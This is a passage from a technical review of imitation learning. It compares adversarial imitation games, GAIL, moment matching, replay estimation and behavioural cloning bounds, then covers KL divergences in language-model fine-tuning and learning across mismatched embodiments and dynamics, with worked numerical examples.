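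A comparison with maximum causal entropy would have been more informative. One could use it to predict where the demonstrator is likely to be, then plan the learner's route to minimise the expected distance from that prediction. This learner would have the right loss and dynamics but wouldn't prepare for the worst case, so the comparison would show whether that preparation helps. Chen and colleagues criticise entropy methods at length for their sensitivity to unused loops, but didn't include any of these methods in their experiments.

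### Grid learners with less ability than the demonstrator

Two further grid experiments gave the learner a different embodiment from the demonstrator. In the first, the demonstrator's moves always succeeded, while the learner's succeeded with a probability between 0.9 and 0.5. In the second, the grid contained between 20 and 60 obstacles that only the learner had to go round. The adversarial method again had a lower loss than maximum margin planning in every setting.

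These experiments test the paper's main claim most directly, but they leave several questions open. The plots don't show the smallest loss that the learner's body would allow, which Chen and colleagues could have found with a single planning calculation because they knew the demonstrator's true policy. Without it, one can't tell how much of the loss comes from the method and how much is unavoidable because the learner is clumsy or blocked. Chen and colleagues also don't explain how they adapted maximum margin planning, which doesn't represent the learner's dynamics separately.

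At the upper end of the obstacle test, 60 obstacles leave only 21 of the 81 cells free. If the obstacles were scattered at random, most learners would start in a small enclosed area, with no detour to find. A low loss would then mean choosing the best cell in that area to wait in, which is a legitimate test of the loss function but not of navigation.

In both experiments, the learner could do less than the demonstrator. The paper opens with an example of a learner that is worse at crossing barriers but faster, yet neither experiment tests a learner with any such advantage. The experiments also used exact models of the learner's and demonstrator's dynamics, as the method requires, so they don't show what happens when a designer's model of either body is slightly wrong.

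### Filming a basketball game

In the last experiment, the learner had to imitate how a human expert turned a camera left and right while filming high school basketball games. The recordings come from *Mimicking Human Camera Operators* by Chen and Carr (2015; a different Chen), who had trained a regression model to predict the operator's camera angle from noisy tracking of the players. Disney Research published what appears to be the same collection, with 47 training sequences and 2 test sequences. Chen and colleagues used 46 sequences, half for training and half for testing.

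The sequences average 376 frames at 60 frames a second, so each lasts about six seconds and the whole set just under five minutes. In every frame, 14 numbers describe where the players are. Chen and colleagues rounded the camera's angle to one of 61 values between −30 and 30 degrees, and its speed to one of five, which gives the 305 states. Their features were the angle, the speed, the squares of both, and the products of angle and speed with each of the 14 player numbers. (They count 33 features, although the ones they list add up to 32.)

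They compared seven methods:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Plain regression | Predicts the angle from the players' positions in the current frame |
| Constrained regression | Does the same, then moves the prediction to the nearest angle the camera can reach |
| Regression with memory | Also uses the camera's previous position |
| Maximum margin planning, two versions | With and without the operator's starting angle |
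| Adversarial method, two versions | With and without the operator's starting angle |

The first two regressions jittered because the predicted angle jumped whenever the players' positions did. The regression with memory followed the operator well at first and then drifted away. Maximum margin planning's errors were too large for the scale of the bar charts, so Chen and colleagues left it off. The adversarial method produced smoother movements than the regressions and had significantly lower squared and absolute errors. As with the grid, the results are in plots, so there are no exact error figures to compare.

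Chen and colleagues remark that their method's output resembles that of the regressions, and the features may explain why. The only facts about the recorded angles needed to fit a line by least squares are their total and the totals of their products with the player numbers, and the adversary has to match these same totals. The adversarial method therefore starts from much the same evidence as plain regression, then adds constraints on speed and a model of how the camera can move. These additions may account for most of the improvement in smoothness. The experiment can't separate their effect from that of the game, because the only baseline that planned smooth camera movements without an adversary, maximum margin planning, failed.

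The planner may also have had better information than the regressions. Chen and colleagues used the recorded player positions instead of building a model to predict them. Planning works backwards from the last frame, so if the planner had the positions for the whole clip, it could start turning the camera before the players ran. A camera at a live game couldn't do that. The regressions used only the current frame and, in one version, the previous camera angle.

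In the camera test, the learner controlled the same kind of camera as the operator. Chen and colleagues chose this test to show the benefit of separating the explanation of the demonstrations from the loss, and it partly supports that claim. It provides no evidence about differences in embodiment, which they tested only on simulated grids.

### Later tests

The only direct extension is the 2021 paper by Bashiri and colleagues, which came from the same university and shares an author, Brian Ziebart. No independent group appears to have repeated the 2016 experiments.

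Besides timing the two methods, Bashiri and colleagues trained policies in a grid world with four different losses and counted how often each policy chose the wrong action. Training on straight-line distance gave fewer wrong actions than training on a 0–1 loss, a loss for mismatched actions, or a table of random numbers, even though the final score didn't measure distance.

Bashiri and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway, where the car could change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic. They made the demonstrations noisy on purpose by drawing them from a maximum entropy policy. The adversarial method did well on the original highway and on four new ones, while maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's method got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. They attribute the decline to noise, since a larger sample makes it more obvious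 that the demonstrator isn't optimal.

The highway test measured something different from the 2016 experiments, though. The training loss was a table of random numbers, and Bashiri and colleagues evaluated a new policy, planned using the weights w as a reward, rather than the learner's policy from the game. They did this to make the comparison fair to methods that output a single deterministic policy. The result is evidence that the weights can be useful as a reward in practice, even though the game doesn't guarantee this, but it provides little evidence about how well the game's own policy imitates. The comparison again left out maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, although the demonstrations came from a maximum entropy policy.

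Both players in the 2021 game have the same dynamics, so the two grid experiments of 2016 seem to be the only tests of this method in which the learner and the demonstrator have different bodies.

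## Other losses and other adversaries

In Chen and colleagues' game, the designer fixes the loss and the adversary chooses how the demonstrator behaves. Most other adversarial imitation methods take the demonstrator's behaviour as recorded and let the adversary choose the standard for comparing the learner with it.

### An adversary who chooses the reward

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, let the adversary choose the reward weights. The learner looks for the mixture of policies ψ that achieves

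max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

where μ(ψ) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the learner and the demonstrator. The expression in brackets is the learner's advantage over the demonstrator if the reward weights are w. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. (In Chen and colleagues' game, w keeps the adversary's averages in line with the recordings. Here it is the adversary's move.)

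The value of this game is never negative. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same whichever player commits first. If the adversary commits first to some weights, the learner can reply with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. The value is positive if the learner can beat the demonstrator on every feature at once.

This can happen in the barrier example. Time steps and barrier crossings are both bad, so we count them with a minus sign. The four recordings that include a stumble average 5.25 steps and 0.75 crossings. A learner with the same body that climbs in 70% of runs, and goes round without stumbling in the rest, averages 5.2 steps and 0.7 crossings. It does better by 0.05 on both features, so it earns more than the demonstrator whatever weights the adversary picks. Abbeel and Ng's method would also match the wasted time. If the designer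 doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes the value zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, the learner plans the best policy for the current weights, and the adversary then shifts weight towards the features where the learner is furthest behind the expert. The final learner is an equal mixture of these policies. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

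Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulator of a three-lane highway. One demonstrator drove fast, ignored collisions, and had 1.1 of them per second. The learner drove just as fast but had 0.5 per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, and the learner drove at medium speed without doing either. Abbeel and Ng's method copied both demonstrators' faults. But Syed and Schapire's learner also drove at medium speed, without collisions or leaving the road, when it had no demonstrations. Its improvement on the slow demonstrator therefore seems to have come from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad, rather than from the demonstrations.

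### An adversary who tells the two apart

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the weights with a *discriminator*. This is a classifier D(s, a) that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. Their method, known as GAIL, has the objective

min over π of max over D of E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π_E[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

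where H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ is its weight. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

Training alternates between two steps. The first runs the current policy and adjusts the discriminator to separate its behaviour from the recordings. The second changes the policy slightly to reduce log D, so that it produces more pairs that look like the demonstrator's. The policy and the discriminator are both neural networks, and neither needs a model of the dynamics, because the learner can act and observe the results. The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

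For a fixed policy, the best discriminator compares how often each pair occurs in the learner's and the demonstrator's behaviour. If a pair makes up 30% of the learner's behaviour and 10% of the demonstrator's, then D = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. With this discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal, up to a constant, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of frequencies, which is zero only if they are identical. GAIL therefore has one particular loss built in, so a designer can't use the distance between two robots as the loss, although they could in Chen and colleagues' game.

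Ho and Ermon also showed how GAIL relates to inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that inferring a reward by maximum causal entropy and then training a policy on it amounts to bringing the policy's state-action frequencies close to the demonstrator's. The restrictions on the reward determine what "close" means. It is the distance between average feature vectors for Abbeel and Ng's linear rewards, and the learner's largest shortfall on any one feature for Syed and Schapire's weights. Both measures miss differences that the features leave out, whereas a neural discriminator can respond to any difference between state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon argue that there is little reason to infer a reward first if the aim is to act like the demonstrator, especially since many methods for inferring one solve a whole reinforcement learning problem at every step.

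Ho and Ermon tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrators trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with few recordings. On the hardest, a humanoid learning to walk, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behavioral cloning never got above 60%. But cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task, and it never has to run the policy during training. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the demonstrators had needed to learn the tasks from the true reward.

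### Why GAIL's final discriminator explains nothing

When the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrator's exactly, D is 0.5 for every pair that either of them produces. The cost log D is then −0.69 for all of these pairs, so it doesn't favour one action over another. The objective doesn't constrain D for pairs that neither produces, such as the commuter crossing the reopened bridge. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) concluded that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward and designed one from which a reward can be extracted.

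The discriminator is useful during training because it measures how the learner still differs from the demonstrator. Once those differences are gone, it has nothing left to measure, so GAIL imitates the demonstrations without explaining them.

### Test functions and the imitation gap

Reward weights and discriminators both assign numbers to state-action pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat a large family of imitation methods as games in which the adversary chooses a test function f from some set F:

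min over π of max over f in F of E_π[ Σ f(s_t, a_t) ] − E_π_E[ Σ f(s_t, a_t) ]

They call the averages of these functions *moments*. They want to limit the *imitation gap*, which is the demonstrator's expected reward minus the learner's, under the demonstrator's true reward. If the negative of that reward is in F, the gap can't be larger than the maximum over f in F.

A learner that can copy the demonstrator exactly can always bring this maximum to zero. In Chen and colleagues' game, the value is usually positive even for such a learner, because it doesn't know where the demonstrator will be. The two games also protect against different things. For example, the earlier demonstrator on the track spends 75% of the time at position 1 and the rest at position 2, and a designer might measure only the mean.

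| Learner | Mean position | Expected 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stands only at the ends, matching the mean | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| Cautious mixture from Chen and colleagues' game | 1.67 | 0.58 |

If the reward is proportional to position, the first learner earns exactly as much as the demonstrator, so it solves the moment-matching game perfectly even though it is in a different position from the demonstrator 84% of the time. The second learner matches the demonstrator's position more often but may earn more or less than the demonstrator, depending on whether the reward rises or falls with position.

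### Three kinds of moment

Swamy and colleagues distinguish three ways to set up the test functions. The first uses rewards for single steps, averaged over complete runs of the learner and the demonstrator. The other two use *action values*, where an action's value is the expected total reward from taking it and then following a given policy to the end. The second compares the learner's and demonstrator's actions in states the demonstrator visited, which requires only recordings. The third compares them in states the learner visits, which requires a demonstrator who can say what they would do there. *DAgger*, a method from 2011, takes the third approach by letting the learner act and asking the demonstrator to label the states it reaches.

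| What the test functions measure | What training requires | Bound on the imitation gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Running the learner | εT | GAIL, maximum entropy, maximum margin planning |
| Action values in the demonstrator's states | Recordings only | εT² | Behavioural cloning |
| Action values in the learner's states | Running the learner and querying the demonstrator | εHT | DAgger |

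Here T is the number of time steps and ε is the remaining training error, averaged over time steps and scaled by the largest possible size of the test functions. The bounds omit constant factors. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so an average error of ε adds up to about εT over a run. An action value can be as large as T because one action may affect every later reward, which gives a second factor of T. In the third row, the demonstrator's policy takes over after the learner's action, so the second factor is only H, the *recoverability constant*. H is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator acts from then on.

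The CLIFF example shows how the same training error can have different consequences. An agent walks along a cliff for 100 steps. One action takes it over the edge, and it can never climb back. The demonstrator never falls. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for falling and for each later step at the bottom, so falling on the first step gives a total penalty of 100.

Suppose the average training error is 0.001. If the test functions are rewards, this error includes every step the learner spends at the bottom after a fall. A learner that falls at the start in one run in 1,000 has an expected cost of 0.1, or 0.001 per step, so its imitation gap is 0.1.

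Training on only the demonstrator's states never includes the bottom of the cliff. The learner can now fall at the start in one run in ten, since an error of 0.1 at one step still averages only 0.001 over 100 steps, and its imitation gap is 10. This is the *compounding error* problem, in which one mistake takes the learner somewhere the recordings don't cover and the loss continues from there.

Querying the demonstrator doesn't help at the bottom of the cliff, because no action leads back up. H is therefore about T, and the bound in the third row is again εT². In another example, LOOP, the demonstrator gets back on track in one step, so H is 1 and the bound is εT.

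The bounds compare methods with equal training error, but methods can need different amounts of effort to reach that error. In CLIFF, getting the reward error down to 0.001 requires a learner that falls 100 times less often. Finding a good policy can also be harder with reward matching. If four actions are available at each of 16 steps and every sequence leads somewhere different, a reward-matching learner may have to search 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, trajectories. In the other two settings, the learner has only 16 separate choices among four actions.

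Swamy and colleagues' experiments gave mixed evidence on how much this matters. On simulated control tasks, their reward-matching method outperformed GAIL, and on one task it needed far less data than cloning. But cloning also found the best policy on both tasks in that comparison once it had enough recordings. A test with a drone in a forest gave clearer evidence for choosing the test functions carefully. The demonstrator passed some trees on the left and others on the right. DAgger fit the average direction, and the drone flew into the first tree it met. With test functions that rewarded swerving in either direction, the drone got through.

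### When the learner matches chance

These bounds assume that the designer knows the demonstrator's true averages. In practice, the designer estimates them from a limited number of recordings, and a learner that matches the estimates too closely also fits their sampling error.

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, give an example with two states, left and right. The demonstrator always takes the green action, which leads to either state with equal probability. By chance, the recordings contain more visits to the right state than to the left. A cloned policy takes the green action in both states, which is correct. A moment-matching learner visits the right state less often in its own runs than the demonstrator does in the recordings, so it sometimes takes a red action there that the demonstrator never took. If the right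 state is dangerous, the learner gets into trouble more often because it matches the recorded frequencies too closely.

Cloning fails in the opposite situation, where the demonstrator visits many states and the recordings miss some of them. A clone has no data on how to act in a missing state, but a moment-matching learner can find which action leads back to recorded states.

*Replay estimation* combines the two. It splits the recordings in half, clones a policy from the first half, and runs this policy many times in a simulator. The averages come from the simulated runs wherever the clone is likely to agree with the demonstrator, and from the second half of the recordings everywhere else. The learner then matches these combined averages. In the two-state example, the simulated runs split almost evenly between left and right, so the learner gains little by taking the red action.

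The worst-case imitation gaps grow as T²/N for cloning, T/√N for moment matching and the smaller of T^(3/2)/N and T/√N for replay estimation, where N is the number of recordings. These are the values for T = 100, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of states:

| Recordings | Cloning | Moment matching | Replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
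| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Supervised cloning overtakes the moment-matching game when there are enough recordings. Replay estimation avoids this problem but needs an accurate simulator of the demonstrator's environment.

### The case for cloning

For years, researchers took the factor of T² as a reason to avoid cloning on long tasks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that it need not apply if the clone minimises log loss, as most modern ones do. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, its policy is one of |Π| candidates, and the total reward in a run lies between 0 and R. With n recordings and probability at least 1 − δ, the imitation gap is at most

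8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound doesn't depend on the horizon. With a million candidates, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recordings, the gap is at most 0.14, whether the task has ten steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T. Previously, only methods that query the demonstrator were known to achieve this linear growth.

The proof compares complete trajectories. Until the learner first disagrees with the demonstrator, both have taken the same actions, so they are equally likely to be in any given state. The probability that they disagree at least once is therefore the same whether we follow the learner or the demonstrator, so we can estimate it from the recordings alone. The learner loses nothing in a run without a disagreement and at most R in any other run.

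Log loss keeps this probability small because the log losses of the individual actions add up to the log loss of the whole trajectory. Minimising their sum is maximum likelihood estimation for complete trajectories, and the error falls with the number of trajectories, regardless of their length. The older analysis guaranteed only that the average error per step would fall at that rate, which in CLIFF still allows a learner to make one large error at the start.

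Foster and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with Swamy and colleagues' bounds. A clone with a training error of 0.001 may still have a gap of 10 in CLIFF, but under Foster and colleagues' conditions, log-loss training on enough recordings makes the total chance of falling small as well. One of those conditions is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a neural network usually does. If each step has its own policy, as the 2022 analysis of replay estimation allows, log |Π| grows with T and the quadratic dependence can return.

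Foster and colleagues also proved that when parameters are shared in this way, querying the demonstrator can't in general improve on the log-loss rate. In their experiments, which agreed with the theory, the imitation gap didn't depend on the horizon on a simulated walking task, and it shrank slightly as the horizon grew on an Atari game. The guarantee is weaker for demonstrators who act randomly. The gap falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and when each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of recordings needed can grow with T² again.

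### Continuous actions and limited models

A robot's steering angle or motor torque can take any value in a range, so the chance that a learner chooses exactly the demonstrator's value is usually zero. The two then disagree almost immediately, and the argument about the first disagreement is no longer useful. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this difficulty is real and not just a gap in the proof. They constructed control problems in which the errors of any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on recordings grow exponentially with the horizon, even though the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and the system tends to settle down after a disturbance.

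The recordings in their construction fit two systems, each with its own demonstrator. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. The actions that imitate the demonstrator in one system destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell which system it is in. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem if it uses only the recordings. The result depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, whereas Chen and colleagues' method assumes they are known.

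On one such system, an ordinary clone did worse in the long run than random control inputs. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than the clone. Committing to four or eight actions at a time, known as *action chunking*, improved the diffusion policy further. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that an ordinary clone can work well if the demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues for both action chunking and varied demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* recommends testing robot policies on complete tasks, since a low loss on held-out recordings doesn't guarantee success.

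Foster and colleagues' result also assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of complete sequences, which is zero if the distributions are identical. For sequences of T steps, log-loss training can produce a model whose error is about T times that of the best available model. If the best model's error is 0.0001 and sequences have 1,000 steps, that is 0.1. They proved that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can have this problem. A different estimator avoids it in principle, but requires a min–max optimisation that is impractical at scale. They also showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm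 can do much better in general.

Querying the demonstrator can help a limited learner in another way. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a demonstrator's policy can be much more complicated than the value of its actions. For example, a commuter might choose between two equally fast lanes by some elaborate habit. A clone has to learn the habit, but a learner that knows the lanes are equally good can pick either.

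Their algorithm, OVI, uses the third kind of moment. It trains the policy one time step at a time, starting with the first, and asks the demonstrator for actions in the states the learner reaches. It needs a model that can represent the demonstrator's action values, but not necessarily the demonstrator's policy. They proved that under this weaker condition, no method that uses only recordings can succeed in general without needing resources that grow with the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. Foster co-wrote the 2024, 2025 and 2026 papers, which together support cloning only for learners that can represent the demonstrator well.

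Viano and colleagues compared OVI with cloning, DAgger and SPOIL, a 2025 method that learns values from recordings alone. They ran simulated control tasks with 50 random seeds. The demonstrator was a neural network 64 units wide, and they made the learner's network progressively narrower. Methods without queries had ten recorded trajectories, and methods with queries had ten rounds of queries. OVI got more reward than the other three methods, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. This is good evidence that combining values with queries helps small learners, though only when the demonstrator is available to answer.

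### Language models and the choice of divergence

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the terms used for robots, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example answers by maximising the probability of each token given the text before it. It is therefore behavioural cloning with log loss, and Foster and colleagues' theory applies to it directly. In their small experiments with text generation, the imitator's performance depended little on the length of the text, though the results were less clear-cut than for the control tasks.

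Log loss also determines how a model behaves when it can't copy the demonstrator exactly. For a demonstrator π_E and a learner π, the expected log loss of a complete answer y is

E_π_E[ −log π(y) ] = H(π_E) + KL(π_E ‖ π)

where H(π_E) is the entropy of the demonstrator's answers, which the learner can't change. Minimising log loss therefore minimises the second term, the *forward KL divergence*:

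KL(π_E ‖ π) = Σ π_E(y) log( π_E(y) / π(y) )

The forward divergence, KL(π_E ‖ π), weights each answer by how often the demonstrator gives it, so the loss is large if the learner rarely gives an answer that the demonstrator gives often. The *reverse* divergence, KL(π ‖ π_E), weights each answer by how often the learner gives it, so the loss is large if the learner often gives answers that the demonstrator would rarely give.

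Suppose people reply to complaints formally 45% of the time and informally 45% of the time. The rest of the time, they mix the two styles in one of three awkward ways, which occur 4%, 2% and 4% of the time. A small model can't reproduce this pattern and can learn only one of two policies. The broad policy gives each of the five kinds of reply 20% of the time. The narrow policy is formal 90% of the time, uses the three mixtures 7%, 1% and 1% of the time, and is informal 1% of the time.

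| Loss | Broad policy | Narrow policy | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (supervised fine-tuning) | 0.56 | 1.45 | Broad |
| Reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.60 | Narrow |
| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | 0.30 | 0.36 | Broad |

Forward KL is *mass-covering*. It favours the broad policy because the narrow one almost never gives the informal reply. But the broad policy produces an awkward mixture 60% of the time, compared with 10% for people. Reverse KL is *mode-seeking*. It favours the narrow policy, which almost always replies in a way people often do, even though it almost never gives the informal reply. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is in between and only slightly favours the broad policy here. If the model could represent the human pattern exactly, all three losses would be zero for the same policy, and the choice between them wouldn't matter in this way.

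Which loss is better depends on the use. The narrow policy is better for answering customers, who want a sensible reply, but a simulation of how customers are answered needs both styles.

The losses also require different data. Forward KL requires only recorded answers, while reverse KL requires the demonstrator's probability for each answer the learner writes. People can't supply these probabilities, but a larger language model can when it trains a smaller one, which is called *distillation*. With human demonstrations, a discriminator can replace the missing probabilities, since its output gives the ratio between the learner's and the demonstrator's frequencies.

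Viano and colleagues apply their analysis to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Earlier theoretical methods inferred a reward for complete answers and then had to search over exponentially many of them. OVI uses action values to judge each token separately, which in theory takes exponentially less computation. They see this as one reason why it works well in practice to train a model on its own output and to score its reasoning steps as well as its final answer.

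## When the learner cannot do what the demonstrator did

GAIL and the other matching methods push a learner towards the demonstrator's states and actions, but a learner with a different body may be unable to produce them. In their survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a slow robot that can't become fast by copying a fast robot's actions. They distinguish changes in the dynamics alone, caused by a worn motor, a low battery or a slippery floor, from differences in body, which also change the states and actions themselves. In the first case, the two robots still share a set of states, so their states can be compared directly. In the second, somebody has to decide which of the learner's states match which of the demonstrator's.

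### The correspondence problem

Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn named this the *correspondence problem*. *Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002) describes it in terms of subgoals, which can be states, actions or effects on the world. The demonstrator passes through a series of subgoals, and the learner, starting from a corresponding point, has to find actions of its own that lead through corresponding subgoals.

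The definition does not specify what "corresponding" means. For two animals of the same species, an observer can match left arm to left arm and tail to tail, as Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002) note in *The Correspondence Problem*. A robot on wheels has no obvious match with a person. *Like Me?* emphasizes effects. On this view, a learner imitates successfully if it produces corresponding effects by whatever means its body allows, and how well it has done depends on the measure someone chooses.

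Alissandrakis and colleagues studied the problem with chess pieces on an empty board. A queen moves around and another piece follows, using only moves that bring it closer to the queen's next square. If the queen moves three squares east, a rook can do the same in one move and a king in three. A bishop stops beside the target square because it can never land on a square of that colour. A knight also stops beside it, although it could reach the exact square in three jumps (one west and two north, then two east and one south, twice). The first jump would take it further away, so the rule doesn't allow it. ALICE, their learning method, overcomes this limitation by searching the piece's past moves for sequences that happened to produce the right displacement.

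The measure of distance matters too. Suppose a rook's target is one square away diagonally, and the distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Moving one square east leaves the distance at 1, so the rook stays where it is. If the distance is the sum of the two gaps, the same move reduces the distance from 2 to 1, and the rook arrives on its second move.

### Following a faster robot

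Different imitative losses likewise favor different behavior. Suppose a demonstrator robot patrols a corridor from cell 0 to cell 8 and back, moving two cells per time step. The learner robot also has eight steps but can move only one cell per step. Four possible losses are the number of steps on which the robots' actions differ, the distance between them summed over all steps, the number of the demonstrator's stopping places that the learner never visits, and their final distance apart.

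| What the learner does | Different actions | Total distance | Places missed | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps out, four back | 0 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Four steps out, waits one, three back | 1 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Eight steps out | 4 | 26 | 0 | 8 |
| Stands still | 8 | 32 | 4 | 0 |

A learner that copies the actions turns round at cell 4, halfway along the corridor. A learner that minimises the total distance also turns round there, but waits a step before heading back to meet the demonstrator. Only the loss for missed places makes the learner go to the far end, which it reaches just as the demonstrator returns to its start. The final distance is useless here because the demonstrator finishes where it started, so a learner that stands still would count as a perfect imitator by that measure.

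The total distance is a *timed* loss, since it compares the robots' positions at the same moment. A slow learner adds to it at almost every step, however well it behaves. On the way out, it falls one cell further behind each step, which adds up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. This extra loss would be harmless if it were the same for every policy, but the learner can reduce the later loss by giving up on the far end, so the timed loss changes what it does. That suits a robot that carries the demonstrator's tools and needs to stay close, but not a night watchman that needs to reach the far end. Chen and colleagues used a timed distance in their grid tests.

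A goal loss works only if the state includes what the demonstrator achieved. If the demonstrator went to the far end to fetch a parcel, the designer can add the parcel's position to the state and set the loss to zero once the parcel is at cell 0. The learner then makes the whole trip if it has 16 steps.

### What a mismatch in dynamics can cost

Suppose the robots share their states, actions and reward, and differ only in their dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) works out how much this difference can affect maximum causal entropy IRL. The learner receives the share of time the demonstrator spends in each state, with later steps discounted, and looks for the most random policy that produces the same shares under its own dynamics.

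They measure the mismatch by taking an action in a state, adding up the absolute differences between the two robots' next-state probabilities, and finding the state and action for which this sum is largest. A distance of 0.1 means that, at worst, 5% of an action's outcomes lead somewhere else. The bound is

|V(π₁) − V(π₂)| ≤ γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × distance

where V is the expected total reward under the true reward function and |R|max is the largest reward or penalty for one step. π₂ is the policy the learner finds, and π₁ is the one it would have found if the demonstrator had shared its dynamics.

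With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound on the loss is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9, and no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The learner could therefore lose almost all of its reward when only one outcome in twenty differs. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, we need a distance of at most about 0.011, or a difference in one outcome in 180. With γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.1 gives a bound of 990, which is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 100.

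Viano and colleagues call the bound tight and give the example of a fork where one turn leads to a place worth 1 at every later step and the other to a place worth −1. The demonstrator always tries to take the good turn but slips into the bad one 5% of the time. The learner never slips, so to match the share of time the demonstrator spends in each place, it has to take the bad turn on purpose in 5% of runs, which lowers its return by 0.9.

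This is only a tenth of the bound, because the slip can happen only once. The loss is much larger on a cliff path where the demonstrator has a 5% chance of falling at every step. If each step on the path is worth 1 and each step at the bottom is worth −1, a learner that never slips has to jump off with a probability of 5% at every step to match the demonstrator's shares of time, and it loses about 6.2. When the chance of falling is much smaller, the loss comes very close to the bound. A better proof therefore couldn't lower the bound much for such small chances, although many tasks lead to smaller losses than the cliff path.

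### When no policy can match

A learner can match a clumsier demonstrator by making mistakes on purpose, but it can't match a steadier one. If the demonstrator always reaches the good place and the learner's best attempt succeeds 90% of the time, no policy will get the learner there as often as the demonstrator.

Viano and colleagues derive a test for this from a simple accounting rule. The share of time in a state must equal the contribution from runs that start there plus the contribution from arrivals:

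ρ(s′) = (1 − γ)P₀(s′) + γ Σ ρ(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

Here ρ is the demonstrator's share of time in a state, P₀ is the probability of starting there, T is the learner's dynamics, and the sum runs over all states s and actions a. The recordings fix ρ, so the equations are linear in the only unknowns, the policy's action probabilities. According to their theorem, a matching policy exists exactly when these equations have a solution in which the action probabilities in each state add up to 1.

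That condition is necessary but not sufficient. At the fork, the equations for the 90% learner have a solution in which the learner takes the good turn with "probability" 1.11 and the bad one with −0.11. A correct test must also rule out negative probabilities, which a linear programme can do.

Chen and colleagues' game avoids this difficulty, because only the adversary has to match the demonstrations, and it has the demonstrator's dynamics.

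### An opponent who takes the controls

Viano and colleagues' remedy is to train the learner against a different kind of adversary, an opponent that takes control of the learner with probability 1 − α at each step and makes the worst available move. The opponent represents the possibility that the demonstrator's dynamics were worse than the learner's by a distance of up to 2(1 − α).

If the opponent takes control at the fork 5% of the time and always chooses the bad turn, it accounts for all the demonstrator's slips. The learner can then match the recordings while choosing the good turn whenever it has control. After training, the opponent is gone and the learner never takes the bad turn, so the loss from the mismatch falls from 0.9 to zero.

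The general guarantee is weaker, because it replaces γ × distance in the bound with γ × distance + 2(1 − α). With the earlier numbers and α = 0.95, the bound rises from 9 to 19, which is close to 20, the most that any two policies can differ. Viano and colleagues derive a better bound for cases where no policy can match the demonstrator, but most of the support for the method comes from experiments.

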